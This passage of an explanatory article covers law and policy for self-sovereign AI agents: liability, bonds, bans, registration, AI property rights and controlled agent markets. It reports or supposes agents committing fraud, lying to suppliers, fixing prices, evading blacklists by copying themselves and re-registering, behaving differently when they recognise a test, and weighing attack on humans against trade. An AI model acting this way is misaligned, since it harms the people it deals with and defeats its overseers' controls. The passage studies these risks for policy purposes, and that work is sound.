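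Developers can also face claims. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The judge didn't decide whether the developers were liable, and the case concerned a death rather than lost money. The European Union's new product-liability rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, cover software but don't compensate for purely financial losses, so a European whose agent wasted their savings would need a different legal claim.

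Each of these claims can only be brought against a person or company. If an agent has copied and modified itself many times, its behaviour may have little connection to the original design. Qu and colleagues warn that tracing the harm to a particular developer could then be very difficult.

### Can an AI own property?

No country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name, and some American states have ruled out legal personhood in advance. Idaho excluded AI from personhood in 2022, and North Dakota in 2023. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies there from recognising an AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, and would make their owners or users responsible for harm.

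In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons", but in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Wyoming has allowed software to manage certain companies since 2021, but the company owns the assets and its members control the company.

An AI that is denied ownership can still spend from a wallet it controls. The denial mainly matters afterwards, because a victim can't sue the agent and a host can't enforce a contract against it.

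Qu and colleagues therefore consider a limited form of legal personality, similar to that of a company. A court could fine the agent, order it to stop doing something or require it to carry insurance. This wouldn't imply that the agent had human rights. The main danger is that developers would keep the profits and leave the agent with the liabilities. Qu and colleagues answer that courts should be able to freeze or seize the agent's funds, and that people who enable or benefit from the agent should also remain liable.

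They also mention requiring the agent to post a bond, money it loses if it breaks the law. The bond might have to be very large. In the earlier fraud example, the agent had $500, the fraud paid $2,000, and the chance of discovery was 10%. The expected gain would be zero if the agent also lost a $17,500 bond when the fraud was discovered. That is more than the advance rent on a new unit in the growth example. An honest agent that posted such a bond for each unit would take 161 days to double instead of 78.

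A bond deters an agent only if the agent takes the possible loss into account, and the agents in *BAGEN* were poor at predicting even their own running costs. But the bond would still provide money for victims if the agent's wallet were empty.

### Ban them, register them, give them rights or confine them

A government could ban self-sovereign agents by making it an offence to release or knowingly host one. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that a full ban would push agents towards crime by shutting them out of lawful work, much as drug prohibition worsened the harms of the drug trade. Ball also considers such agents inevitable and has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release them. Qu and colleagues agree that regulation and central control could make these agents rarer but couldn't prevent them entirely.

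Making these agents rarer could still be worthwhile. Developers and hosts have addresses and assets, so a ban could deter many of them even if the agents ignored it. Ball's argument also depends on agents being able to support themselves through lawful work. None of the 23 businesses in the short trials made a profit, and Ball himself expects competition to push pay for online gig work down to subsistence level. An agent that can't support itself legally may turn to crime with or without a ban. The case against a ban will become stronger if agents get better at earning money legally.

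Ball would rather give each agent a permanent identifier, like a US Social Security number. Most agents would be traceable to a human user. If an agent without a user committed crimes, it would lose access to lawful businesses and have its assets frozen. Otherwise it could trade under some restrictions, which might include bans on buying houses or operating bulldozers. Nobody could rent large amounts of compute anonymously, though people could still speak anonymously online.

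The system's weak point is that an agent can change its identity much more easily than a person can. A blacklisted agent could copy its code and memory to a new server and register as a newcomer. Ball suggests that the system could identify agents by model and ban every self-sovereign agent that runs on the same model once some of them had committed enough crimes. That would make a new registration useless, but it would also punish innocent agents, and people can disguise downloadable models by modifying them. Requiring a bond with each registration might work better, because an agent would lose money each time it abandoned an identity.

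Ball acknowledges that nobody is close to building the system and doubts that the American government could lead the effort successfully. Parts of it would be useful sooner. For example, a merchant could benefit from knowing which customer an agent works for, even if no self-sovereign agent ever appeared.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose the more radical step of letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They worry that people and powerful AIs with conflicting goals could each have a reason to attack first. These rights would let the two sides trade repeatedly, and both would lose that trade if they fought.

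A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an AI could seize resources worth 10 units but would then lose trade worth 1 unit a year. If it values each year's trade at 95% of the previous year's, all the trade is worth 20 units, and peace is the better choice. If it values each year's at only 85%, the trade is worth about 6.7, and it does better by attacking. (These numbers are illustrative.)

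Property rights could also make an attack more likely to succeed. An AI that keeps its earnings can buy more chips, while human work may become less valuable to it as it improves. Salib and Goldstein reply that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that does everything better than people can gain by paying them for some tasks, which frees its limited compute for more valuable work. This shows that trade is better than no trade, but an AI might gain still more by taking the land and power that people use. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, agents trade only as long as they would gain less by force. The proposal is therefore much more persuasive if people can still defend themselves.

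In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify the markets where agents trade by whether those markets were designed or emerged on their own, and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. They expect a large, unplanned market with few barriers to the human economy to develop by default, and they want people to design more controlled markets instead. They suggest, for example, giving each user's agent the same starting budget in an auction for scarce resources, so that richer users can't simply outbid everyone else.

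Agents are useful largely because they can buy and sell in the outside world, so a closed market would lose much of its value. Agents and their owners would also have a strong incentive to get around the restrictions. A partly open market could reduce these problems by limiting how fast money or orders leave it. In the earlier example, 2,000 agents all tried to rent five chips on the same day and pushed the price up by 40%. If the market let through orders for only 1,000 chips a day, the price would rise by about 4%. However, the last agents would have to wait until the tenth day, and those with urgent work would look for a way around the limit.

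No published trial has tested any of these four policies on self-sovereign agents, and no such agent is known to exist. Developers could test some of them on ordinary agents first. In Andon Labs' business simulations, for example, they could require some agents to post a bond and compare how often agents with and without one lied to suppliers or fixed prices. They could also let agents open new accounts after a ban and count how many returned under a different name. These experiments would cost little more than the inference, though a model that recognised the simulation might behave differently.
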